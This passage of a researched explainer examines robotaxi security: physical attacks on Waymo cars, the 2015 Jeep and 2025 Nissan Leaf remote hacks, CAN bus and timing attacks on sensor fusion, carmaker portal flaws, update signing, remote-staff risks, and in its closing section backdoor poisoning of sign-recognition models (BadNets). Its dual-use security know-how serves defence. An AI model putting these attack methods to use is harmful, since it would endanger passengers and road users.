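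Both passengers still spoke well of robotaxis. Green felt "like a sitting duck," but she concluded that a Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing service, where drivers had made her uncomfortable. Sorman-Nilsson thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. These points are reasonable, since a locked car with no driver removes one possible source of danger to the passenger. But the passenger's safety also depends on the windows holding, and Watson's windshield did not hold.

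### Why nobody can say how common this is

Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence," which could well be true. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even a thousand serious attacks that year would have affected one ride in 15,000. But neither Waymo's statements nor the press coverage of these incidents includes a systematic count or a rate per ride or mile.

Public databases don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an incident monitor that collects cases from the news, so it can't show how many attacks were never reported. Its entry on the San Francisco attacks, *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. Austin, Texas, had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but those are mainly things the vehicles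 did, such as colliding with something, blocking traffic or ignoring police directions.

Police records would probably be incomplete too. In Denver, Waymo reported only seven of at least 30 attacks to the police. Robotaxi operators are unusually well placed to count attacks, because their cars record their surroundings and the operators know when a car gets stuck, but they may have little interest in publishing the number.

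One person can also greatly affect a local count, as in the Denver case. If police had stopped him in September, the city might have had hardly any incidents that fall. The woman arrested in connection with a dozen vehicles had a similar effect, and a San Francisco man charged in 2025 over four incidents allegedly did too. If a few people cause a large share of the vandalism, arresting them could reduce it considerably, but that wouldn't work for a crowd that forms once and then disperses.

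### What the attackers want

The clearest motive is protest. Safe Street Rebel openly opposed the expansion of robotaxi services. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyzed 325 public comments on the subject to identify people's objections. Danger to the public came up in 76 sentences, and harm to public transit, walking and cycling in 17. Many commenters also found the vehicles' behavior unpredictable. Because the study examined comments rather than attacks, it is better evidence of people's grievances than of what leads someone to interfere with a car.

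Lost work is a plausible motive in Denver, because the company that owns the man's Corolla leases cars to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo. But he hasn't explained himself, and he may dislike robotaxis for other reasons. The man who attacked Fulop's car was angry at the passengers for paying a robot. He may have been worried about jobs, or he may have hated the technology more generally.

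Fear of surveillance is another possible reason for attacks, since robotaxis constantly film the street. In 2017, people near a San Francisco animal shelter reportedly put a tarp over a patrolling security robot and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The evidence that this fear has led to attacks on robotaxis is weaker.

The motives of crowds are harder to interpret. After the 2024 fire in Chinatown, Fortune (2024) wrote that it was unclear whether celebrations had got out of hand or people had meant to attack a robotaxi. The Los Angeles fires happened during a protest about immigration, not self-driving cars. An empty car is an easy target for people angry about something else, because it stops for anyone and has no driver to defend it.

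Robbers and harassers stop a robotaxi to reach the person inside. Most other attackers probably don't care whether the car is occupied, and some would prefer it empty. Pranksters such as Walz want attention or amusement, and they may lose interest once the prank is no longer funny.

### Cameras, police and lawsuits

Robotaxis are well equipped to record a crime, but the footage isn't always useful or available. Sorman-Nilsson found it reassuring that the car's cameras were filming the men on e-bikes. In Denver, however, the police had video and still couldn't identify the man. Watson asked Waymo for footage of the attack on him, and the company refused because it saw no proper legal basis for his request. According to Barmann, the police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged vehicle, wanted to press charges.

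Prosecution has worked better when there was obvious damage. The San Francisco man accused of four incidents faced felony vandalism charges. In the Denver case, prosecutors saw no damage and therefore no crime, even though the man had repeatedly trapped vehicles in traffic. The police classified the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief," although he thought his life was in danger. Treating an attack on an occupied robotaxi mainly as damage to the operator's property ignores the risk to the passenger, who is the person most in danger.

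Waymo can also sue people itself if it can identify them, as it did with two Bay Area residents in 2024. A lawsuit over $2,000 in cleaning costs would hardly be worth the legal fees, but a court order to stay away from the vehicles might be.

Some cities prepare their emergency services for stranded robotaxis. San Antonio's police and fire departments have guides on handling an unresponsive vehicle, contacting its operator and redirecting vehicles away from an emergency. This can clear a road faster, whatever caused the blockage. Operators can also withdraw service from an area, as Waymo did in Los Angeles. That protects passengers and vehicles, but it also achieves the goal of protesters who want robotaxis off the street.

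*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes a city that keeps traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and punishing jaywalkers more strictly. In the alternative, the city gives pedestrians more of the street and moves drop-off points to the edge of busy commercial districts. Fences might reduce casual interference, but they would inconvenience everyone on foot to protect the cars from a small number of people.

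### Should the car be able to push past someone?

Fulop said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens passengers. He wanted the robotaxi to drive away, as a taxi driver would have. Waymo's software doesn't let passengers take over from the driver's seat, and its remote staff wouldn't move the car with the attacker so close.

People often come close to robotaxis for harmless reasons, which makes it hard for software to pick out attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people harmlessly approach the car ten times on each of 15 million rides a year, and that the software mistakes one of them for an attacker once in 100,000 encounters. The software would make 1,500 such mistakes a year. If there were also 300 real attacks and the software recognized all of them, five out of six alarms would be false. A car that pushed forward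 at each alarm would usually be moving toward an innocent person, perhaps a police officer signaling it to stop or someone trying to return a lost phone.

A remote worker could check the cameras before the car moves, which should prevent many of these mistakes. But the worker would have to decide quickly and might not see a person crouching beside a wheel. Even a correct decision to drive away could injure someone. The man in San Francisco was trying to lift the car and could have fallen under it if it had driven off. Many people would accept that risk to save a passenger's life, but probably not to save a windshield. It may be hard to tell from a camera image whether the passenger's life is in danger.

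There are less dangerous options. A car could back away if the road behind it is clear, or leave through a smaller gap at walking speed once nobody is in front of it. This might have shortened the January attack, because the man kept moving around the car. It would not have helped Green, whose harassers stood in the car's way. Watson wanted to sound the horn, and letting passengers do so would be even simpler. The noise might scare off an attacker or bring help, although the bystanders in January sided with the attacker.

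## Can someone break into a vehicle's computers and control it?

A person can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, but controlling its internal network might also let them steer it. Researchers have remotely gained partial control of the steering and brakes of ordinary cars, most famously a Jeep in 2015. Carmakers have since added defenses against each step of that attack, and most of the recent break-ins at hacking contests reached only entertainment units and chargers. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously taking remote control of a self-driving vehicle on a public road.

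### Messages with no sender

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, each responsible for something such as the brakes, power steering or door locks. Many of them communicate over a shared pair of wires called a controller area network (CAN) bus. Every message reaches every unit on the bus. It starts with an identifier for its subject, such as engine speed, which each unit uses to select the messages it needs.

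The basic design has no way to verify who sent a message. If the power steering receives a parking command, it can't verify whether the command came from the parking system or from a radio that someone has tampered with. This was less of a problem when cars had no wireless connections.

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the problem became more serious. In 2010, researchers from two American universities showed that someone who could send messages on a car's CAN bus could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker with that much access could simply cut a cable. A year later, the same researchers got in remotely, through routes that included Bluetooth and the car's cellular connection. Steering became a target once cars could park themselves and keep to their lane, because the power steering then had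 to accept commands from the bus.

A gateway is the usual way to keep an intruder in one part of the car. It is a computer that connects separate networks and forwards only certain messages between them. For example, it might let the entertainment unit receive the car's speed, so that the music gets louder on the highway, but block any steering command from that unit.

Automated driving also needs a faster network than CAN. *Vulnerability Analysis of Time Synchronization in Automotive Ethernet* (2022) gives speeds of 500 kilobits per second for CAN and 100 megabits per second for the Ethernet links replacing it. An uncompressed color image of 1242 × 375 pixels, small by current standards, contains about 11 million bits. It would take 22 seconds to send over CAN, but about a tenth of a second over Ethernet. Cameras and lidars therefore tend to use Ethernet, while the brakes and steering often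 still use CAN.

### From the cellular network to the Jeep's brakes

Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, compared the designs of many cars before choosing a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The Jeep had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and several features that let computers move the car. Its touchscreen radio was connected to both of its CAN buses, including the one with the brakes and steering, with no gateway in between.

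The radio had its own connection to the Sprint cellular network, and one of its internal services accepted commands from that network. This let the researchers run their own software on the radio from anywhere in the United States, without physical access to the car or any action by the driver.

This was not yet enough to control anything outside the radio, because the radio's main processor couldn't send arbitrary CAN messages. A second chip in the same unit could send them, so Valasek and Miller used the main processor to replace that chip's software with an altered version. They could then send any message they liked to the brakes, steering and engine.

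The control units still limited what these messages could do. The most powerful commands were diagnostic ones, meant for mechanics, and most units ignored them above about 5 to 10 mph. At low speed, the researchers could use a maintenance function to disable the brakes. They could also turn the steering wheel by imitating the parking system, but they first had to silence the real system with a diagnostic command, because its contradictory messages made the car switch the feature off. This attack therefore also worked only at low speed. An attacker who forged the car's speed might have got around the limit.

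In an earlier test on a Toyota Prius, the brakes followed whichever of two conflicting messages arrived more often. The Jeep's reaction was safer, but it let an attacker disable collision prevention just by sending conflicting messages.

Valasek and Miller demonstrated the attack with a *Wired* reporter at the wheel. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The brake attack worked only at low speed, so the car was probably moving slowly by then. Losing power in highway traffic is also dangerous, and cutting the transmission required no control of the brakes or steering.

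The researchers had first told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014. The company released a patch on July 16, 2015, five days before *Wired* published its article. On July 24, Sprint blocked the connection that the attack used and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The recall covered other models with similar radios, including the Dodge Charger and Chrysler 300, according to CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of security flaws.

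### A defense for each step

The quickest fix was to block attackers' access to the car. The patch closed all eight ports (numbered entry points where a computer accepts connections) that a scan had found open on the Jeep. Sprint's block also protected unpatched cars from distant attackers, who would now have to get close enough to use Wi-Fi or a small cellular base station of their own. But a connected car still has to exchange data with phones and its manufacturer's servers, so attackers now look for flaws in the software that handles those permitted connections.

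Signed software addresses the second step, in which the researchers altered a chip's program. The manufacturer digitally signs each program, and the car checks the signature before installing the program. Secure boot repeats this check whenever the computer starts, with each program verifying the next before running it. These checks make it harder for an intruder to install lasting changes, but they don't stop someone from exploiting a mistake in correctly signed software while it is running.

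A gateway would have put another obstacle between the Jeep's radio and its brakes. How much a gateway helps depends on how strict its rules are and how well it can withstand an attack. An intruder who takes over the gateway can change its rules, and one who takes over a unit on the same side as the brakes doesn't need to pass through it.

Message authentication makes up for the missing sender on the CAN bus. The sending and receiving units share a secret key, and the sender adds a short tag to each message:

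tag = function of (secret key, message, counter).

The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter goes up with every message, so an attacker can't record a genuine braking command and send it again. If the tag is 32 bits long, a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being correct. A CAN bus can carry roughly 4,000 full messages per second, so an attacker who filled the bus with guesses would need about 12 days on average to get one accepted.

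However, a standard CAN message holds only 64 bits of data, and such a tag uses half of them, so carmakers have a reason to shorten the tags or protect only the most important messages. As with signed V2X messages, authentication also fails if the attacker controls a unit that has the key, such as a hacked parking system.

### A Nissan that steered itself

These defenses don't help much when a manufacturer implements them badly. In 2025, the Hungarian security company PCAutomotive demonstrated a remote attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. The attack started with Bluetooth and went through the entertainment system to the car's internal networks, according to newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025). Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the researchers could turn the steering wheel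 while the car was parked or moving, but couldn't control the accelerator or brakes.

The route into the Leaf closely resembles the one into the Jeep ten years earlier. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists flaws including poor filtering between CAN buses and a weakness in a chip's secure boot that had been publicly catalogued since 2017. So the Leaf had some of the right defenses, but they didn't work properly.

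TechSpot considers the attack fairly minor, partly because it affects one model and PCAutomotive told Nissan before going public. It also argues that an attacker who can't see the car could do little with remote control except cause random harm. But that harm could be serious, since a sudden turn at highway speed could kill people even if the attacker didn't know where the car was.

### What hackers win prizes for

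Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in Tokyo that pays researchers to break into car equipment through flaws the manufacturers don't know about. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 such flaws in January 2026, nearly all of them in chargers and entertainment units.

The organizer, Zero Day Initiative, offered much larger prizes for attacks that got closer to a car's controls. The table shows some of the Tesla prizes for 2026.

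| Target | Prize | Won? |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment system, through a USB port | $35,000 | Yes |
| Gateway | $100,000 | No |
| Control of the vehicle CAN bus | $200,000 | No |
| Control of the chassis CAN bus | $300,000 | No |
| Autopilot, remotely and with full privileges | $500,000 | No |

The French security company Synacktiv won the $35,000. It could have won a further $100,000 by also taking control of any CAN bus, but Childs lists only the basic prize. The published results include no attempts on the harder targets, so the unclaimed prizes don't prove that those systems are secure. Researchers may have failed to find a way in beforehand, or found one and kept it to themselves. All attempts on Tesla equipment took place on test benches, not moving cars.

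*Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest paid $886,250 for 49 flaws, and that every successful entry on the final day targeted a charger or an entertainment unit. Many of these units are replacement stereos from companies such as Alpine, Kenwood and Sony. *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) argues that they matter because they connect to the rest of the car through the CAN bus. An attacker could therefore use one as a first step, as in the Jeep, but an attacker who stops there can't move the car. A robotaxi operator also has little reason to install a replacement stereo.

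Researchers have got further into Teslas before. In 2022, Synacktiv used the entertainment system to send CAN messages that affected other control units, according to VicOne's *Two Tesla Hacks Triumph at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2023* (2023). Two years later, the company won $200,000 and a car for using a single flaw to gain control of the vehicle CAN bus, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024 Day One Results* (2024).

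That was probably the flaw described in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Without a password, a nearby attacker could exploit the car's communication with its tire pressure sensors and then send any message on that bus. Tesla has fixed the flaw. The later contest rules treat the chassis bus as a separate and more valuable target, so this attack may not have given control of the steering or brakes. But it shows that an attacker doesn't always have to start with the entertainment system.

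### Tampering with the clock

An intruder in a self-driving vehicle's network could also interfere with its sense of time. Cameras and lidars record at different rates, so the fusion software has to work out which image belongs with which scan. It pairs the two with the closest timestamps, provided that

|camera timestamp − lidar timestamp| ≤ tolerance.

The software compares only the timestamps, not what the image and the scan show. If the timestamps are wrong, it may combine data from different moments, and the same object will then appear in two places:

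position error = relative speed × time error.

For a car approaching at 20 meters per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second puts its position in the lidar data 2 meters from its position in the camera data.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called DejaVu. It exploits the way devices on automotive Ethernet agree on the time. The devices can set their clocks by whichever device advertises the best clock, but the basic protocol doesn't require that device to prove its identity.

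The researchers built a small network of four inexpensive computers. Two replayed recorded camera and lidar data, one combined the data, and the fourth belonged to the attacker. The attacker used it to claim to have the best clock, take over as the time source and repeatedly set the time back by a fraction of a second. The camera and lidar computers recovered at slightly different moments, and the software that combined the data began to pair old data with new, even though the timestamps still looked close enough.

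In many cars, the manufacturer decides in advance which device supplies the time, so an intruder couldn't win this election. They would have to imitate the chosen device or delay its messages.

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect on perception by shifting the lidar data in driving recordings by one frame. The table shows the detection scores of two models that combine camera and lidar data, on a scale from 0 to 100.

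| Model and object | Normal | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the camera by one frame made almost no difference to MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's score for cars by only 7.4%. But when both sensors were one frame late, that score fell to 9.6. Both models evidently depend mostly on lidar to locate objects, so the camera can't correct a late scan.

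The drop from 84.1 to 9.7 probably exaggerates the danger, because the usual scoring rule for the recordings used with MVXNet counts a detected car only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. If a box 4 meters long is shifted lengthwise by d meters, the overlap is (4 − d) / (4 + d), which falls below 70% once d exceeds about 0.7. At ten frames per second, a car with a relative speed of 7 meters per second moves that far in one frame. Many of the "missed" cars may therefore have been detected about a meter from their true position. That could still cause a collision in a tight gap, but it is much less serious than not detecting them at all.

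Object tracking depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced a tracking model's accuracy for cars by 73%. Delaying both sensors by five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, because the image and the scan still matched, but a vehicle would then be reacting to a scene half a second old.

Shahriar's team also caused crashes in a simulator running the Autoware driving system. They did this by imitating the lidars on the internal network and sending old scans with new timestamps, not by changing the clock. In one case the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a car that had already passed. No single experiment started with a false clock and ended in a crash, and the team never tested a real vehicle. The recordings also had low frame rates, and a one-frame delay would be shorter and do less harm in a system with more frames per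 second.

A timing attack requires the attacker to be inside the vehicle's network already and to know it well. With that much access, sending false steering commands might be simpler, unless message authentication blocks them. However, a timing attack uses genuine images and scans, so software that looks for fake objects may not detect it.

Signing timestamps and comparing several independent clocks would make the attack harder. The researchers also trained a detector to identify when camera and lidar data no longer match. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when the delay varied randomly. If the vehicle detects a mismatch, it can slow down and leave more space around other road users.

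### No driver, but no owner either

The Leaf's driver could still brake when the researchers turned the steering wheel. A robotaxi passenger usually has no way to take over. A backup computer could stop the vehicle, but only if the intruder can't disable it by the same route.

Full automation also removes a safeguard that limited the attack on the Jeep. A parking system never needs to turn the wheel at highway speed, so the car can reject such a command. A self-driving computer has to steer and brake at every speed, so the vehicle has to accept its commands. An intruder who controlled that computer, or could imitate it convincingly, could also steer and brake at any speed. The remaining protection would be limits on physically dangerous commands, such as a sharp turn at 60 mph, but these can't block every harmful maneuver, because a gentle drift into the next lane is normal and becomes dangerous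 only when another car is there.

On the other hand, a robotaxi has no owner who pairs a new phone every year, plugs a cheap gadget into the diagnostic port or ignores update notices. The operator's technicians maintain the vehicle, can inspect it for tampering and can quickly fix a flaw across the fleet. But the vehicles run much the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them, and the operator's servers become a more attractive target.

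Robotaxis also carry strangers, often alone. The contest rules for the Tesla USB attack required researchers to go through a port that passengers normally use, and a robotaxi passenger might have half an hour with a similar one. Cabin cameras and a booking in the passenger's name should deter most people. A more reliable defense is to keep the passenger screens and USB ports physically separate from the driving network, so that a successful break-in reaches only the entertainment system.

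Criminals attack the internal networks of ordinary cars, mainly to steal the cars. Some thieves reach the CAN wiring through a headlight and send messages that unlock and start the car. This takes a few minutes beside a parked car, and they can then sell it. Remotely steering someone else's car takes much more work for no obvious profit. Valasek and Miller had spent a year just working out which messages controlled their earlier Ford and Toyota. The effort and lack of profit may help explain why nobody is known to have maliciously steered a robotaxi remotely, but they wouldn't deter a government or anyone else who wanted to hurt people.

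The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because self-driving fleets are still small and outsiders can't examine the operators' records. If an intruder made a robotaxi swerve once and then erased the malicious software, the operator might mistake the attack for an ordinary fault unless it had kept a secure record of the messages on the vehicle's network.

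## Can the operator's systems, staff or suppliers be turned against a whole fleet?

An intruder on a robotaxi operator's servers could affect the whole fleet, while someone who breaks into one car's internal network can control at most that car. Researchers have found flaws in carmakers' websites that would have let an attacker unlock and start millions of ordinary cars, though not steer them. The people behind the best-known disruption of a robotaxi fleet through its central systems caused it by ordering rides, without hacking anything.

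*無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (林, 2026) reports that Kara Kockelman, a transportation engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, considers hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis, though she still expects them to be safer than human drivers. She describes a fairly mild consequence: malicious software could force vehicles to stop running until the operator fixes the problem.

### A license plate and 30 seconds

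Carmakers run websites where dealers and employees can look up a car, change who has access to it or send it commands. In June 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and several colleagues found that outsiders could get dealer access to Kia's website. Curry reports in *Hacking Kia* that an attacker would have needed only a license plate number and about 30 seconds to take over a car's account.

Five months later, Curry and Shubham Shah took over an employee's account on the website for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service (unrelated to the satellite network). Curry explains in *Hacking Subaru* that they had first tried the customer app and found it well secured. They then looked for an employee site, because such sites often allow much more than a customer app does. The Subaru site covered the United States, Canada and Japan.

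| | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to know | License plate | License plate, email address, phone number, or last name and ZIP code |
| Remote commands | Lock, unlock, start, stop; horn and lights | Lock, unlock, start, stop |
| Tracking | Current location | Current location and a year of past locations |
| Time from report to fix | About nine weeks | About 16 hours |
| Known malicious use | None | None |

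Which commands worked varied by model. Curry writes that the Kia attack worked on nearly any Kia made after 2013, but the team's list includes many models from 2018 to 2021 on which no remote command worked. The Subaru location history was accurate to within 5 meters, and the file for Curry's mother's car contained about 1,600 positions. When the researchers added themselves to a friend's Subaru account and unlocked the car, the friend got no notification.

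These powers would be very useful to a stalker or a thief, but neither website offered control of the steering or brakes. An earlier round of research on Kia and other carmakers had a similar result on a larger scale. Curry estimated that attackers could have located, unlocked and started 15.5 million vehicles, or disabled their starters.

A robotaxi operator needs similar commands to run its service, and misusing them is more dangerous when a passenger is in the car. Someone with a stolen staff account might change the destination, or unlock the doors while a harasser stands outside. Operators have stricter logins than the Subaru site had, but they have to protect every website that can connect to the vehicles, including old ones that few employees remember.

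Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells vehicle software, says in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses much faster than before. His company benefits from concern about security, but the claim is plausible because software can do tedious work well, such as searching a website for forgotten employee functions. Operators can use the same tools to search their own sites before attackers do.

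### How a vehicle checks an update

An over-the-air update can change anything the vehicle's software does, so it would give an attacker far more power than a dealer website. The main protection is a digital signature that the vehicle checks before installing the update. The operator uses a secret key to sign a short fingerprint computed from the update file. If an attacker changes even one character in the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one and the vehicle rejects the update.

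The vehicle also has to check the version number. Otherwise an attacker could send it an old update with a valid signature and a known flaw.

A single key on a server connected to the internet would be a weak point. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, therefore uses keys that the company stores offline to certify which software is genuine, and an online server to decide which vehicle gets which version. The vehicle installs an update only if both agree. An intruder on the online server can withhold updates, for example, but can't make the vehicle accept new malicious software.

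A company can also require several signatures. Suppose there are three keys, each with an independent 1% chance of theft, and an update needs any two of them. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

compared with 1% for a single key. The benefit mostly disappears if the company keeps all three keys in the same safe.

An attacker can defeat all of this by altering the software before the company signs it. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had got into the system that assembled its network management software. SolarWinds had signed the altered updates itself, so the signatures were valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. To prevent this, a company can have two separate machines assemble the software from the same source code and compare the results, and require a second engineer to review each change to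 the code.

Staged updates limit the damage if those checks fail. An operator with 4,488 vehicles, the size of Waymo's fleet in November 2026, might send an update to 1% of them first, which is about 45 vehicles. If a fault shows up in one vehicle in 100 each day, the chance of seeing it at least once among those 45 in a week is

1 − 0.99^(45 × 7) ≈ 96%.

Releasing updates in stages works much better against accidents than against attackers, because malicious software can stay inactive until a set date, by which time the whole fleet has it. Staging also delays urgent repairs. An operator whose vehicles are driving into closed freeway lanes may not want to wait a week before fixing most of them.

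### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Their replies show in unusual detail what someone could do with a stolen staff account.

| Company | Ordinary powers | Most direct control | Where staff sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the vehicle's questions, suggest a path | Move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
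| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, lock or unlock doors, restart systems | Drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None | United States |

A Waymo vehicle that sends a request for help stays in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. Only a special team in the United States can use the 2 mph function, and Waymo said in its reply that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff can take over only when the car is nearly or completely stationary and every other option has failed.

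The trucking company Aurora restricts its staff further. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, argues that outsiders can't drive its trucks remotely because the trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration commands from anyone. This is a good reason to leave out remote driving, but an attacker who could install altered software might add it.

Baidu has described a more direct remote driving service for its robotaxis in China, in which staff sit at a console with a steering wheel and pedals and can take over when a vehicle's software can't handle a situation. An intruder with access to such a console could do more than one who could only suggest paths, unless the vehicle's own software blocked dangerous commands.

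Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving safety, rejects the industry's distinction between assisting and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he contends that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. For security, though, it matters a lot whether remote staff can only make suggestions or can control the vehicle directly, because a false suggestion still has to pass the vehicle's own checks and direct control may bypass some of them.

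### When the link fails or the advice is wrong

A vehicle that loses contact with its remote staff should still be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo says its vehicles can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Zoox's vehicles can also pull over without a connection. Jamming the cellular network around a robotaxi would therefore probably strand it rather than make it crash.

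Delay is a greater problem for remote driving than for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 meters in that time. A vehicle waiting for someone to explain a road closure can tolerate that delay if it checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect.

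The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But the senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. Checking the path for obstacles may not catch this kind of mistake, because the path can be clear until a child steps out from behind the bus. The error was apparently unintentional, but someone with a stolen account could give the same wrong answer on purpose.

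An attacker might also overwhelm the remote staff with requests for help. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 15 seconds, the staff could answer 280 a minute. If every vehicle requested help at once, the last one would wait almost 11 minutes, or more than 21 if half the staff were unavailable. Tampering with traffic signals across a city could produce such a surge. According to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*, a power outage in San Francisco has already left many robotaxis standing in busy streets.

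### The argument over staff abroad

Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors could physically seize an overseas center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles." The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's remote staff work there, through outside vendors. None of the other six companies uses remote staff abroad.

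Waymo's description of its system makes the scenario hard to believe in that form. The Philippine staff can only respond to requests from vehicles, they can't use the 2 mph function, and only about 35 are on duty at a time. People who seized a center could give false answers for a while, or stop answering. Waymo could disconnect the center and move the work elsewhere, as its system already does during outages.

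More realistically, someone could bribe or threaten an employee, whether in Michigan or Manila. Manila's distance makes it harder for Waymo and the American police to investigate, and the employer there may have to follow foreign laws on access to data. Waymo requires a physical security device for logins, restricts each account to the tasks its owner has trained for, and bans personal phones from the work area. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the remote assistance program in 2025, including its cybersecurity.

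Members of Congress from both parties raised concerns. In February, Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to investigate remote staff based abroad (Carter, 2026). On March 31, Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices and announced legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

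A separate transportation bill would require the remote staff of driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May (Holland & Knight, 2026). Keeping staff in the country would make investigations easier, but it would do little to stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

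### Fifty bookings on one street

Riley Walz organized a mass booking of Waymos to a dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk one day in July 2025. Nobody got into the cars, and Waymo charged each of the 50 participants a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). The overnight shutdown that followed therefore cost the group only $250.

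Encryption and signatures can't prevent this, because every booking was genuine. Hong notes that California required operators to follow federal cybersecurity guidance at the time.

Taxis with human drivers have the same weakness. In September 2022, attackers placed mass orders with Yandex Taxi that sent dozens of drivers to one part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. A human driver who sees 20 other taxis waiting on a dead-end street can refuse to enter it. A robotaxi could also refuse if the booking system counted the vehicles already heading there.

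The simplest defense is to send no more cars to a street than it can hold. If a dead end has room for five waiting cars, the system can send five and ask the sixth customer to walk to the corner. This would also help after a concert, when many people really want a ride from the same place. A higher no-show fee would discourage some pranksters, but customers who can't find their car would have to pay it too.

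Someone trying to block an ambulance or a police car could spread the bookings over several streets so that none reached its limit. They would need many accounts with working payment methods, which would leave traceable records. Stolen accounts would make this easier, and the operator would then have to notice a suspicious pattern across the city.

### A model taught to fail

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the driving software during training, using poisoned examples that teach the model to make a particular mistake whenever a chosen trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. The stop-sign stickers described earlier instead exploit mistakes that a finished model already makes. A backdoor's trigger can be very simple, because the model learns to react to it.

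Three researchers at New York University, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, demonstrated this with traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). They took training photographs of stop signs, added a small mark such as a yellow square the size of a sticky note, and labeled the altered signs as speed limits. Training then minimizes roughly

error on ordinary signs + error on altered signs,

where the "correct" answer for an altered sign is the attacker's label. The finished model recognized ordinary signs about as well as an untampered one, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs with the mark as speed limits.

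Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor, since testers wouldn't know to include its trigger. Retraining may not remove it either. When the researchers retrained a backdoored model for American signs to recognize Swedish ones, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25%.

The experiment tested only a sign detector that sorted signs into a few broad groups, not a complete vehicle. The researchers also controlled the training, whereas an outsider would first have to get poisoned examples into an operator's data. There are several ways to attempt this:

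- Developers may start from a public dataset or a model that someone else has trained, and either could already contain the backdoor.
- Outside companies often label images for developers, so a dishonest worker could attach wrong labels to images with the trigger.
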